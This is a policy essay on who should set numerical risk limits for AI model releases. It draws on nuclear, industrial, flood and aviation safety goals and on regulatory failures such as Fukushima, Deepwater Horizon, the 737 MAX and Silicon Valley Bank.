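Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. For the hypothetical release, analysts would trace the steps from the model's answers to an epidemic. They might find that the risk passes 0.2% once the model can guide a beginner through growing a pathogen. The agency would then make that ability the capability threshold and test for it.

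A regulator can also compare each release's estimated risk directly with the limit. Because the estimates were unreliable in 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought the comparison should inform decisions without determining them. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, for instance, the company might have to notify the regulator or run more tests, and the regulator might be able to veto the release.

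In their view, committing to a risk threshold also makes it hard for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along, and it lets developers choose the cheapest way to meet the limit.

A numerical risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to judge each step of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. Regulators may also need to make their own estimates.

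A legislature that sets a risk limit of 0.2% but delegates the risk estimate controls very little if officials can defend any figure between 0.01% and 1%. They could approve or refuse the release as they preferred and describe either decision as a finding of fact.

Since 2024, practice has moved partly toward what Koessler and colleagues recommended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that now bases its thresholds on outcomes. The developer will stop work on a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its listed threats if it can't reduce the danger. However, the test doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, and below that threshold the company itself weighs the risks against the benefits.

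Researchers have also begun to quantify the risks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that splits an attack into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each, and combines the results into a range of expected yearly damage. Researchers have applied it to cyberattacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to replace verbal thresholds with measurable ones. But it finds no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

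*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues against waiting for better estimates and recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds, with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. Adding a margin of safety takes a position on the burden of proof, because a wider margin blocks more harmful models but also more harmless ones.

Their definition of intolerable risk also depends heavily on what counts as harm. A November 2024 draft covered malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After consulting outside experts, they added large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, and the definition now includes an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Scientists can measure a change in norms, but they can't determine by measurement whether it is unwelcome.

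### Why AI risk is still hard to estimate

The advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds still looks sound in 2026. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best way to model AI risk. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also noted that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are.

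Analysts can model only a few of the ways a disaster might happen, so their estimates are often lower bounds, but a regulator enforcing a limit needs to know how high the risk could be. If analysts put the hypothetical release's risk at 0.1% but have covered only a third of the danger, the true figure is 0.3%, and the release should fail even if every life counts equally.

Most current risk models also assume that the steps of an attack are independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 20% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But an AI model that is good at one step is likely to be good at the others. In the extreme case where the steps all succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%. Analysts rarely have enough data to tell where the actual chance falls between these figures.

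They also cannot check their answers against past catastrophes, so they often rely on expert opinion. Because suitable experts are scarce, some analysts have tried using language models to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the models used to estimate the danger resemble the systems being assessed.

Estimates can still be useful when the absolute numbers are poor. Two models might give very different estimates of expected damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. An agency could then choose the better safeguard with some confidence, even though it couldn't say whether the remaining risk was below the legislature's limit.

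### Dividing up the decision

The legislature should decide the values and the burden of proof. Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators to companies because companies don't bear all the harm a disaster causes, but this doesn't show that an agency should choose the limit when a legislature could.

Scientists who don't also decide on releases should estimate the risk. An agency that did both could adjust the estimate to suit the decision it wanted. Separating the two jobs is difficult in practice because the scientists would need information from companies, which know what their models can do, and from governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them.

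The agency's job is to turn the limit into tests and apply them. Bommasani and colleagues say governments should be able to update thresholds as technology changes, and even replace the measure they are based on. An agency can do this faster than a legislature, but it must keep to the same limit on risk. Officials will sometimes face a value choice the legislature never considered. Richardson would let them work out an answer in public, while Tucker would want elected politicians to make the final decision.

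| Component | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms, places and years count, and the baseline | Legislature | This determines whose deaths the regulator can ignore |
| Extra weight for mass death, and the weight of future people | Legislature | Evidence can't show which weights are right |
| The maximum risk, or the rate at which benefits offset deaths | Legislature | People disagree about what a benefit is worth, and some bear the risk without sharing the benefit |
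| Burden of proof | Legislature | This determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive |
| The probability and size of a disaster, with the range of disagreement | Independent scientists | These are questions of fact, and people who don't decide on releases have less reason to bias the answer |
| The size of the benefits | Independent scientists | This is also a question of fact, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate |
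| Capability thresholds and safety tests | Agency | They follow from the limit but need technical skill and frequent updating |
| How to treat doubtful test results | Agency, by rules published in advance | There are too many for a legislature to settle, but they can change the outcome |
| Whether a particular model passes | Agency | The agency is applying a rule that others have set, and a minister might give in to pressure to bend it |

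## Who chose the risk limits used in nuclear power, industry and aviation?

Legislatures have rarely set a maximum risk. Regulators and ministers wrote most of the limits for reactors, chemical plants and aircraft, usually after legislators had asked for safety without saying how much. The Dutch parliament is an exception. It set a limit on how often the coast may flood.

### The American reactor goals

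Congress required "adequate protection" from reactors in 1954 and left the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to define the term. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from 2025, explains that officials had no way to calculate a reactor's overall risk until 1975. They made cautious assumptions about the worst accidents and never quantified the remaining risk.

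After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to spell out its safety aims. In October 1980 its expert advisory committee drafted a first set of numbers, although it described choosing them as a "predominantly social and political task". The committee wanted limits on serious damage to the reactor, on the risk to any one person and on total deaths. It gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people quickly, using the *N*^*a* formula with an *a* of 1.2. It also suggested that operators spend up to $1 million to prevent a delayed cancer death and up to $5 million to prevent an early death.

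The industry had its own figures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed person. Chauncey Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which he compared to the risks of everyday life.

The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with companies, public interest groups and academics. It published a draft in 1982, revised it in 1983 and then tested it for two years without using it in licensing. In August 1986 it issued a final policy statement with two numerical objectives:

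- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the first objective allows a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million. If 2 in 1,000 die of cancer, the second allows 1 in 500,000.

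Many industry commenters had wanted 1% instead of 0.1%. The commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would not be especially concerned about the risk, but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. So the fraction was a judgement about how these people would feel, and another commission could have chosen a different one.

The consultation changed the goals. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, most of whom would get very small doses, so cutting the distance to ten miles made the test stricter. But the advisory committee pointed out that this objective still covered only individual risk, because it took no account of how many people lived nearby. A plant near a million people has to meet the same standard as one near a thousand. The goals also no longer gave extra weight to mass death. The final statement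 dealt with the total harm to society mostly in words rather than numbers, asking that it be comparable to or less than the harm from other ways of generating electricity. It also proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

Congress never voted on the NRC's reactor safety goals. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the commission had approved a statement of "acceptable levels of risk", which needed no other approval. But the goals had limited legal force. They described how safe the NRC wanted reactors to be without legally defining "adequate protection", and the NRC said they couldn't be the sole basis for a licensing decision. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the statement was not a regulation and mainly influenced how staff assessed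 proposed safety upgrades to existing plants.

### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain's limits grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, reported in 1986 that evaluations of risk should be based on public opinion, but that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, to publish guidelines so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

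The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE revised it in 1992, after public comments and a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a reactor at Hinkley Point. The revised version compares each limit with risks people already run:

| Yearly risk of death | What it means | How HSE justified it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a large group of workers should bear | Only fishermen and small groups such as divers ordinarily accept more |
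| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public | Ten times lower than the limit for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near new nuclear stations | Barnes had proposed it, and new stations could broadly achieve it |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable to the public | About the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

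Barnes had wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public, but HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general and applied his stricter figure only to new nuclear stations. The benchmark therefore depended partly on what engineers could achieve.

HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". A risk is tolerable when people are willing to live with it for the sake of a benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it. They still expect the operator to keep reducing it, which is why operators must make risks between the two limits "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping only when the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

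Suppose a plant exposes each of its 2,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death a year, or 0.1 expected deaths a year in total. An upgrade that halved the risk would prevent one expected death over 20 years. If the regulator values that at £2 million, the operator would probably have to buy the upgrade at £5 million, even though the cost exceeds the benefit, but could refuse at £200 million. (These figures are invented.) The plant already met the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the improvement comes from the operator's duty to reduce risk further. Parliament imposed that duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

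HSE found it harder to set a limit for accidents that could kill hundreds. It looked to two comparable dangers on the Thames. At Canvey Island, an industrial area, safety improvements had cut the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 was about the most society would tolerate for a major disaster when it had little choice, and that people could reasonably demand less risk from nuclear power, which they could do without. In 1988 it had concluded that one considerable accident every 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it thought it difficult or impossible to set a maximum number of reactors from risk estimates alone, and preferred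 a limit for each plant.

HSE left it "for Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power" against the risks, and did not claim to have decided whether Britain should have it. The government gave Parliament the opportunity by putting a copy of the document in the Library of the House, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates. When an MP asked the energy secretary what he would do about the document, he replied that HSE's parent commission would consider the comments and form its own view (Hansard, 1988). The following year another MP asked for a study of the document, and the minister simply referred him to the published comments (Hansard, 1989).

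Parliament never voted on HSE's numerical risk limits, but an elected politician, the energy secretary, approved the Sizewell B reactor after the inquiry. HSE had not yet published its limits, so he had to judge without them whether the station was worth having.

### Dutch limits for floods and factories

In 1953 a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Engineers had long argued that no dike could be completely safe and that the right height depended on how high a chance of flooding people would accept. After the disaster, policymakers adopted this approach. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, parliament accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of flooding on the coast after balancing it against the cost of higher dikes.

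Others then borrowed parliament's number. In 1972 a writer named Buschmann combined it with the assumption that a flood would kill about 1 in 1,000 inhabitants, which put each person's yearly risk at 1 in 10 million. He concluded that a risk of that size was negligible, and so used parliament's decision about dikes to judge risks in general.

Industrial limits came from a Dutch dispute over liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a motor fuel. In 1978 an LPG tanker exploded in Spain and killed more than 200 people. Meanwhile, the Dutch environment ministry wanted to restrict where companies could land and transport the gas, and the transport ministry resisted. The cabinet referred the dispute to a working committee. In *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands*, Ale (2023), who was involved in the policy from its early stages, recalls the committee's difficulty. If officials must always choose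 the safest option, and one option is not to use LPG at all, they must ban it. The committee's chair asked whether the search for safer options could stop somewhere, which was possible only if the government defined an acceptable level of risk.

The Dutch government's memorandum on liquefied petroleum gas included limits for individual risk and for group risk, which is the chance that one accident kills many people. Ministers sent it to the House of Representatives around the start of 1984. *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Abbas, Stoop and Aebi, 1997) dates the general Dutch safety goals to *Premises for Risk Management*, an annex to the 1989 national environmental plan. So ministers put the limits before parliament, but as part of their own policy papers.

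For individuals, Dutch rules now prohibit homes and schools where the yearly risk of death from a hazardous plant is above 1 in a million. The group-risk standard for such plants falls with the square of the death toll, like the Dutch nuclear limit. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least *N* people should stay below 1 in 1,000 divided by *N*²:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance | Chance multiplied by deaths |
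|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The last column would stay constant if a regulator counted every death equally, but under the Dutch rule it falls by a factor of ten at each step. The rule is a non-binding guide, but local authorities must consider the group risk and weigh it against the plant's benefits.

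Even limits that were meant to be binding were not always met. Ale reports that about 800 LPG filling stations exceeded them. The government ran out of money after dealing with 204 and put off the rest. Officials did not draw up a full list of places that broke the safety standards until after a fireworks explosion killed 23 people in Enschede in 2000.

### One in a billion flight-hours

American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration, part of the transport department, to set minimum safety standards for aircraft. The agency's rule for airliners requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The figure of one in a billion per flight-hour comes from the guidance on how to comply.

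European regulators use the same figure, and their guidance on the equivalent rule, AMC 25.1309, explains the calculation. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. To apply this to individual systems, they assumed that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight-hours. The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary.

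Regulators started from aviation's existing safety record, with which people had kept buying tickets, and nobody asked passengers what risk they would accept. Because the limit is a rate, it allows more accidents as air traffic grows. At one accident per ten million flight hours, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have one accident a year, and a fleet that flies 50 million would have five. The larger fleet would still meet the standard, and no politician would have to approve the increase.

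### Did the regulators manage without stated preferences?

| Limit | Who chose the number | What it was based on | What elected politicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors: 0.1% of other accident and cancer risks | NRC | Risks that Americans already faced, and a judgement about what would worry neighbours | Congress required "adequate protection" but didn't vote on the goals |
| British industry: 1 in 10,000 a year for the public | HSE | Risks at work and on the roads | Parliament created the duty to reduce risk but didn't vote on the limits |
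| Dutch coastal floods: 1 in 10,000 a year | Parliament | The cost of higher dikes | Parliament decided |
| Dutch hazardous plants: 1 in a million a year for individuals, and a guide for group risk | Ministers, after work by an official committee | Disputed: natural hazards, or largely a symbol | Ministers put the policy before parliament |
| Airliners: one in a billion flight-hours for each catastrophic failure | Aviation regulators | Past accident rates | Legislators asked for minimum standards |

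The American and British cases give some support to the idea that an agency can set a numerical risk limit when the legislature won't. Congress had left "adequate protection" undefined for 32 years when the NRC issued its goals. British regulators increasingly applied HSE's approach to other major industrial risks. The public in neither country had to agree on 0.1% or 1 in 10,000 first. This counts against Tucker's claim that preferences must be settled before power is delegated, at least if he means preferences about a number.

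It counts less against his view that elected politicians should make the big choices about values. The NRC could choose its goals without a vote partly because no plant would lose its licence just for missing them. HSE's limits had more force, but Parliament had already created the main duty, and HSE left the decision on nuclear power itself to Parliament and the public. When a limit required the Dutch government to spend money on hundreds of filling stations, most of the stations stayed as they were. An agency can easily publish a limit that costs little, but one that stopped companies from releasing a profitable AI model would need much stronger political support.

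The survival of these limits also doesn't prove the public agreed with them. Few people have heard of the NRC's goals, and no one can vote against them.

### Did the numbers follow risks people already accepted?

Another explanation is that the limits lasted because they were close to risks that people already ran without complaint. HSE used mining and traffic risks as benchmarks, the NRC used accident and cancer risks, and aviation regulators used the industry's accident record. If this explanation is right, regulators were inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, as Starr had tried to do, more than inventing them.

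To turn a comparison with a familiar risk into a limit, someone has to decide how much of that risk to allow. HSE set its maximum for the public at about the average risk of dying in traffic. The NRC allowed only a thousandth of the risk from all accidents, which made its figure about 200 times stricter. Part of the gap exists because HSE was setting a maximum and the NRC was setting a goal, and HSE's broadly acceptable level is much closer to the NRC's figure. But HSE's two levels for the public still differ by a factor of 100, and HSE justified both by comparing them with everyday risks.

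As HSE conceded, people may also accept a risk from one source and reject an equal risk from another. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* describes criticism of a graph, published in a 1975 American reactor study, that showed reactors were much safer than many familiar hazards. Psychologists objected that the graph left out factors such as dread and control. Other critics pointed out that the figures for familiar hazards came from accident records, while those for reactors came from models that nobody had been able to test.

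Comparisons with everyday risks work best for the risk to one person. They help much less with accidents that kill thousands, and none of the three countries settled on a firm number for those. The NRC dropped the extra weight its advisers gave to mass deaths, HSE abandoned its limit for a whole programme of reactors, and the Dutch treat their group-risk rule as a guide.

The difference matters for AI. Suppose the hypothetical release, with its 0.1% chance of an epidemic that kills one million people, carries that risk every year. If everyone on Earth is equally exposed, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 8 million, which is below HSE's broadly acceptable level and the NRC's objective for accidents. The Dutch formula, though, would limit the yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people to 1 in 1,000 trillion, and the release would exceed that limit by a factor of a trillion. The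 Dutch wrote their rule for local industrial accidents, so it is not a serious proposal for AI. But a legislature would have to choose between limiting the risk to each person and limiting the chance of mass death, and it can't settle that choice by looking at the risks people already accept.

Even a new technology can be compared with familiar risks. Nuclear power was fairly new when regulators began comparing it with cars and coal mines, and a legislature could compare AI with natural epidemics or with reactors. Checking whether a model met the limit would be harder. Aviation regulators could count crashes, and nuclear engineers could at least test valves and pumps, but neither method would help much in predicting what a person might deliberately do with a model. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. With an AI model that could help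 someone make a pathogen, deliberate misuse may be most of the danger.

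## Why did delegated regulators fail to prevent major disasters?

A limit on risk protects people only if a regulator applies it. Aviation regulators wanted an airliner's own systems to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million flight-hours, yet two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in the model's first 22 months of service. Official inquiries have examined the part regulators played in the crashes and in three other disasters: the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Only the bank's supervisor was independent in Tucker's sense, which limits how far these disasters can be used to argue against delegating safety decisions to unelected officials.

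### Fukushima and the ministry that promoted nuclear power

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The cooling systems stopped, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. NISA's officials were ministry civil servants with no special job security, and they could move between promoting the industry and regulating it during their careers.

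Japan's parliament appointed ten people to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, they held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* reports that they believed the accident could and should have been avoided.

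The commission traced the failure to decisions made years earlier. By 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching plant level could knock out all the plant's power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but it never ordered the company to act. Another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told operators that they didn't need to plan for a long blackout because it was so unlikely, and had then asked them to write the justification.

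NISA never stated how likely a large tsunami would have to be before TEPCO had to prepare for one, and by doing nothing, it accepted the risk on behalf of everyone who lived nearby.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five commissioners appointed by the prime minister with parliament's consent. The law attached the authority to the environment ministry but let the commissioners make their own decisions, and restricted staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority required much stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis before reactors could restart. The long shutdown also had drawbacks.

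### Deepwater Horizon and the oil money

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up to find the causes, estimated the economic losses at tens of billions of dollars.

The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department whose director had no protection from dismissal. It was created in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted less regulation and more American oil. MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and enforced the safety rules. In a transcript in E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011), the commission's co-chair Bob Graham called those payments the federal government's largest source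 of revenue after income tax. Citing three former MMS directors, he said the conflict between collecting revenue and enforcing safety had consistently led the department to put revenue first.

The well blew out while its operator, BP, was preparing to seal it temporarily. The crew had checked whether the cement would hold by lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for signs of oil and gas entering. They misread the result of this negative-pressure test and carried on. MMS had no rule that required the test or explained how to interpret it.

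The regulators had problems besides money. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* quotes Graham's remark that they were "consistently outmatched" and lacked expertise. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* lists the commission's main conclusions, including that the immediate causes of the disaster were mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and that neither industry nor government had prepared adequately for the risks of deepwater drilling.

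The interior secretary reorganised MMS soon after the spill, but the commission's co-chairs complained that the new divisions all still reported to the same official. The commission wanted a separate safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term. By late 2011 the department had split revenue, leasing and safety enforcement among three bodies, but all three stayed inside the department, and the head of the safety body could still be fired at any time. The reform dealt with the conflict of missions but did little to insulate the safety regulator from political pressure.

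### Boeing certifies its own aircraft

The president appoints the administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for five years but can dismiss them sooner, and Congress controls the agency's budget. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, partly because it has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing employees did such work on the 737 MAX and that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

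The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so if that sensor failed, the software could keep pushing the nose down until the pilots stopped it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing changed MCAS during flight tests, after its engineers had finished analysing possible failures, and didn't repeat the analysis. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and called the result "catastrophic". The investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. The FAA certified the aircraft in March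 2017 and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157.

The committee's staff blamed Boeing's engineering and management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is often harsh, but the most damaging evidence against the FAA came from the agency's own documents.

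### The estimate of 15 more crashes

According to FlightGlobal, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, and estimated the remaining risk on 3 December. The directive reminded pilots how to respond to this kind of failure. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports the FAA's estimate that, without a fix, the fault would cause 15.4 crashes and kill 2,921 people over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which officials expected by July 2019.

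The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains how the FAA makes such estimates. It multiplies three numbers:

*R* = *E* × *P* × *S*

Here *E* is the number of times the fault is expected to occur in the fleet's remaining life, *P* is the chance that each occurrence leads to an accident, and *S* is the number of deaths divided by the number of people on board. For the MAX, *S* was 1.05 because the FAA assumed everyone on board would die, along with five people on the ground for every 100 on the plane.

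The estimate depended heavily on *P*. The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly, and AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency gave crews 10 seconds to do so. If ten crews in 100 failed, the same formula would give 154 crashes. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that when he did a similar assessment of another fault, the pilots he consulted gave hugely varying answers, so he picked 1 in 100 as a reasonable middle figure.

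In ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, an FAA spokesman defends the agency's method, saying such analyses tend to overstate risk, partly because they take the most conservative approach. The assumption about pilots does not seem conservative, though, since Boeing's own test pilot had failed to respond in time.

Under FAA guidelines, a fault may need correcting if it would cause more than 0.02 fatal accidents over a fleet's life. The estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX was 770 times that threshold. But the guidelines do not require the FAA to ground an aircraft until the fault is fixed. Only the administrator can do that, and the decision is largely a matter of judgement.

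The risk over a few months was much smaller than the lifetime figure. If an average of 2,400 MAX aircraft flew for 30 years, half the eventual fleet of 4,800 that the FAA assumed, they would accumulate 72,000 aircraft-years. The lifetime figure would then imply about one crash per 4,700 aircraft-years. At that rate, if 360 aircraft flew for the eight months until the expected fix, the chance of a crash was about 5%, and the expected number of deaths was about 10.

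| FAA guideline | Limit | MAX on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fatal accidents over the fleet's life, if nobody fixes the fault | 0.02 | 15.4 |
| Expected deaths while a fix is under way | 3 | About 10 |
| Each passenger's risk of death per flight-hour, above which an aircraft should not carry passengers | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 14 million |

(The last row assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.) So an official who looked at the risk to each passenger could have thought the MAX safe enough to fly, while one who looked at total deaths could have wanted to ground it. These calculations are rough, and the FAA may have made different assumptions. The sources disagree about whether the estimate of 15.4 crashes allowed for the emergency directive. The House committee's staff say it did, but the National Academies define this type of estimate as the risk if nobody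 acts. If the estimate ignored the directive, the interim risk was lower than estimated to the extent that the directive's reminder helped pilots.

The first crash was also a reason to doubt the estimate. The MAX had been in service for 17 months, and no more than about 240 aircraft were flying. At the estimated rate of one crash per 4,700 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash in that time was at most 7%. A single crash proves little, but it should have made a much higher rate seem more likely.

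Grounding the fleet would have been expensive for Boeing and the airlines and disrupted travel for many passengers. An informed legislature might have accepted a 5% chance of a crash to avoid this. But Congress and the public did not learn of the estimate until a hearing in December 2019, a year after the FAA made it and nine months after the second crash. In February 2019, FAA officials, including the head of safety, Ali Bahrami, had told two committee chairs that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Bahrami later said he didn't know the details of the estimate, and the FAA refused to tell the committee which senior officials had known about it.

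At the 2019 hearing, the FAA's new administrator, Stephen Dickson, said no number of aviation accidents was acceptable. The FAA's guidelines did contain acceptable numbers, which came from an FAA handbook rather than from Congress. FAA staff had checked the handbook against their own past decisions.

So FAA officials chose how much risk passengers would bear, and passengers had no chance to object or to fly on another aircraft. Publishing the estimate would have had drawbacks, since Jones warned that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". But the FAA could have published the range of estimates and its assumptions so that pilots and foreign regulators could challenge the figure of 99 out of 100.

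A draft FAA review from February 2019 found that MCAS complied with the agency's rules. After the second crash, China, Britain, Australia and others grounded the MAX before the United States did. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) dates the American order to 13 March 2019, three days after the crash.

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA more control over the employees who certify aircraft on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. The FAA could still delegate work to manufacturers. Congress also ordered the National Academies' review, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the reviewers. They found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method and no explicit guidance on how to allow for uncertainty in the results.

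### Silicon Valley Bank and the insulated supervisor

Silicon Valley Bank held much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw their deposits all at once, and the bank failed within days. The collapse was then the second-largest bank failure in US history, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*.

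The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, was far more insulated from politics than the other three regulators because its governors serve 14-year terms and it has its own budget. Its review of the bank's failure, led by Vice Chair for Supervision Michael Barr, concluded that supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew, and did not do enough about the problems they did find (Federal Reserve, 2023).

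When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk. In late 2022 they planned to lower its rating because of these weaknesses, but the bank collapsed before they had finished. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* reports that supervisors had identified clear mismanagement months before the failure.

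Barr also concluded that a "shift in the stance of supervisory policy" at the Federal Reserve had "impeded effective supervision", as quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted changes that, according to KQED, exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny.

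This judgement was the Federal Reserve's own, made by an official who had replaced the person responsible for the 2019 changes. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the Federal Reserve blamed the 2018 reform when it should have blamed inflation and its own interest-rate rises. Whichever cause mattered more, the Federal Reserve also had more than one mission. It was raising interest rates to reduce inflation while supervising banks that would lose money as a result.

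In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed higher capital requirements for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Banks fought the proposal, and the agencies had not adopted it when Barr stepped down as vice chair for supervision in February 2025. His successor, Michelle Bowman, wanted supervisors to focus on a narrower set of financial risks. Supervision had become lighter under one vice chair, stricter under the next and more limited under a third. Tucker's remedy, a precise objective that each official inherits, might have limited these changes, but the existing objective of "safety and soundness" was vague enough to leave each vice chair a lot of freedom.

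### Would independence have helped?

| Regulator | Insulation | Competing aim or dependence | What it failed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | None | Its ministry promoted nuclear power | Order protection against a tsunami that could cut off power |
| MMS | None | It collected revenue from drilling | Require a test of whether the well was secure |
| FAA | Little | It relied on Boeing's staff and information | Find the flaw in MCAS, then ground the aircraft after the first crash |
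| Federal Reserve | Strong | It also set interest rates | Make the bank fix problems that supervisors had found |

NISA, MMS and the FAA were not independent agencies, so their failures are poor evidence against independence. But those failures also don't show that independence would have prevented the disasters. Officials with secure jobs would still have struggled to find the flaw in MCAS if Boeing had kept the simulator result from them. MMS needed people who understood deepwater wells as much as it needed freedom from the revenue targets.

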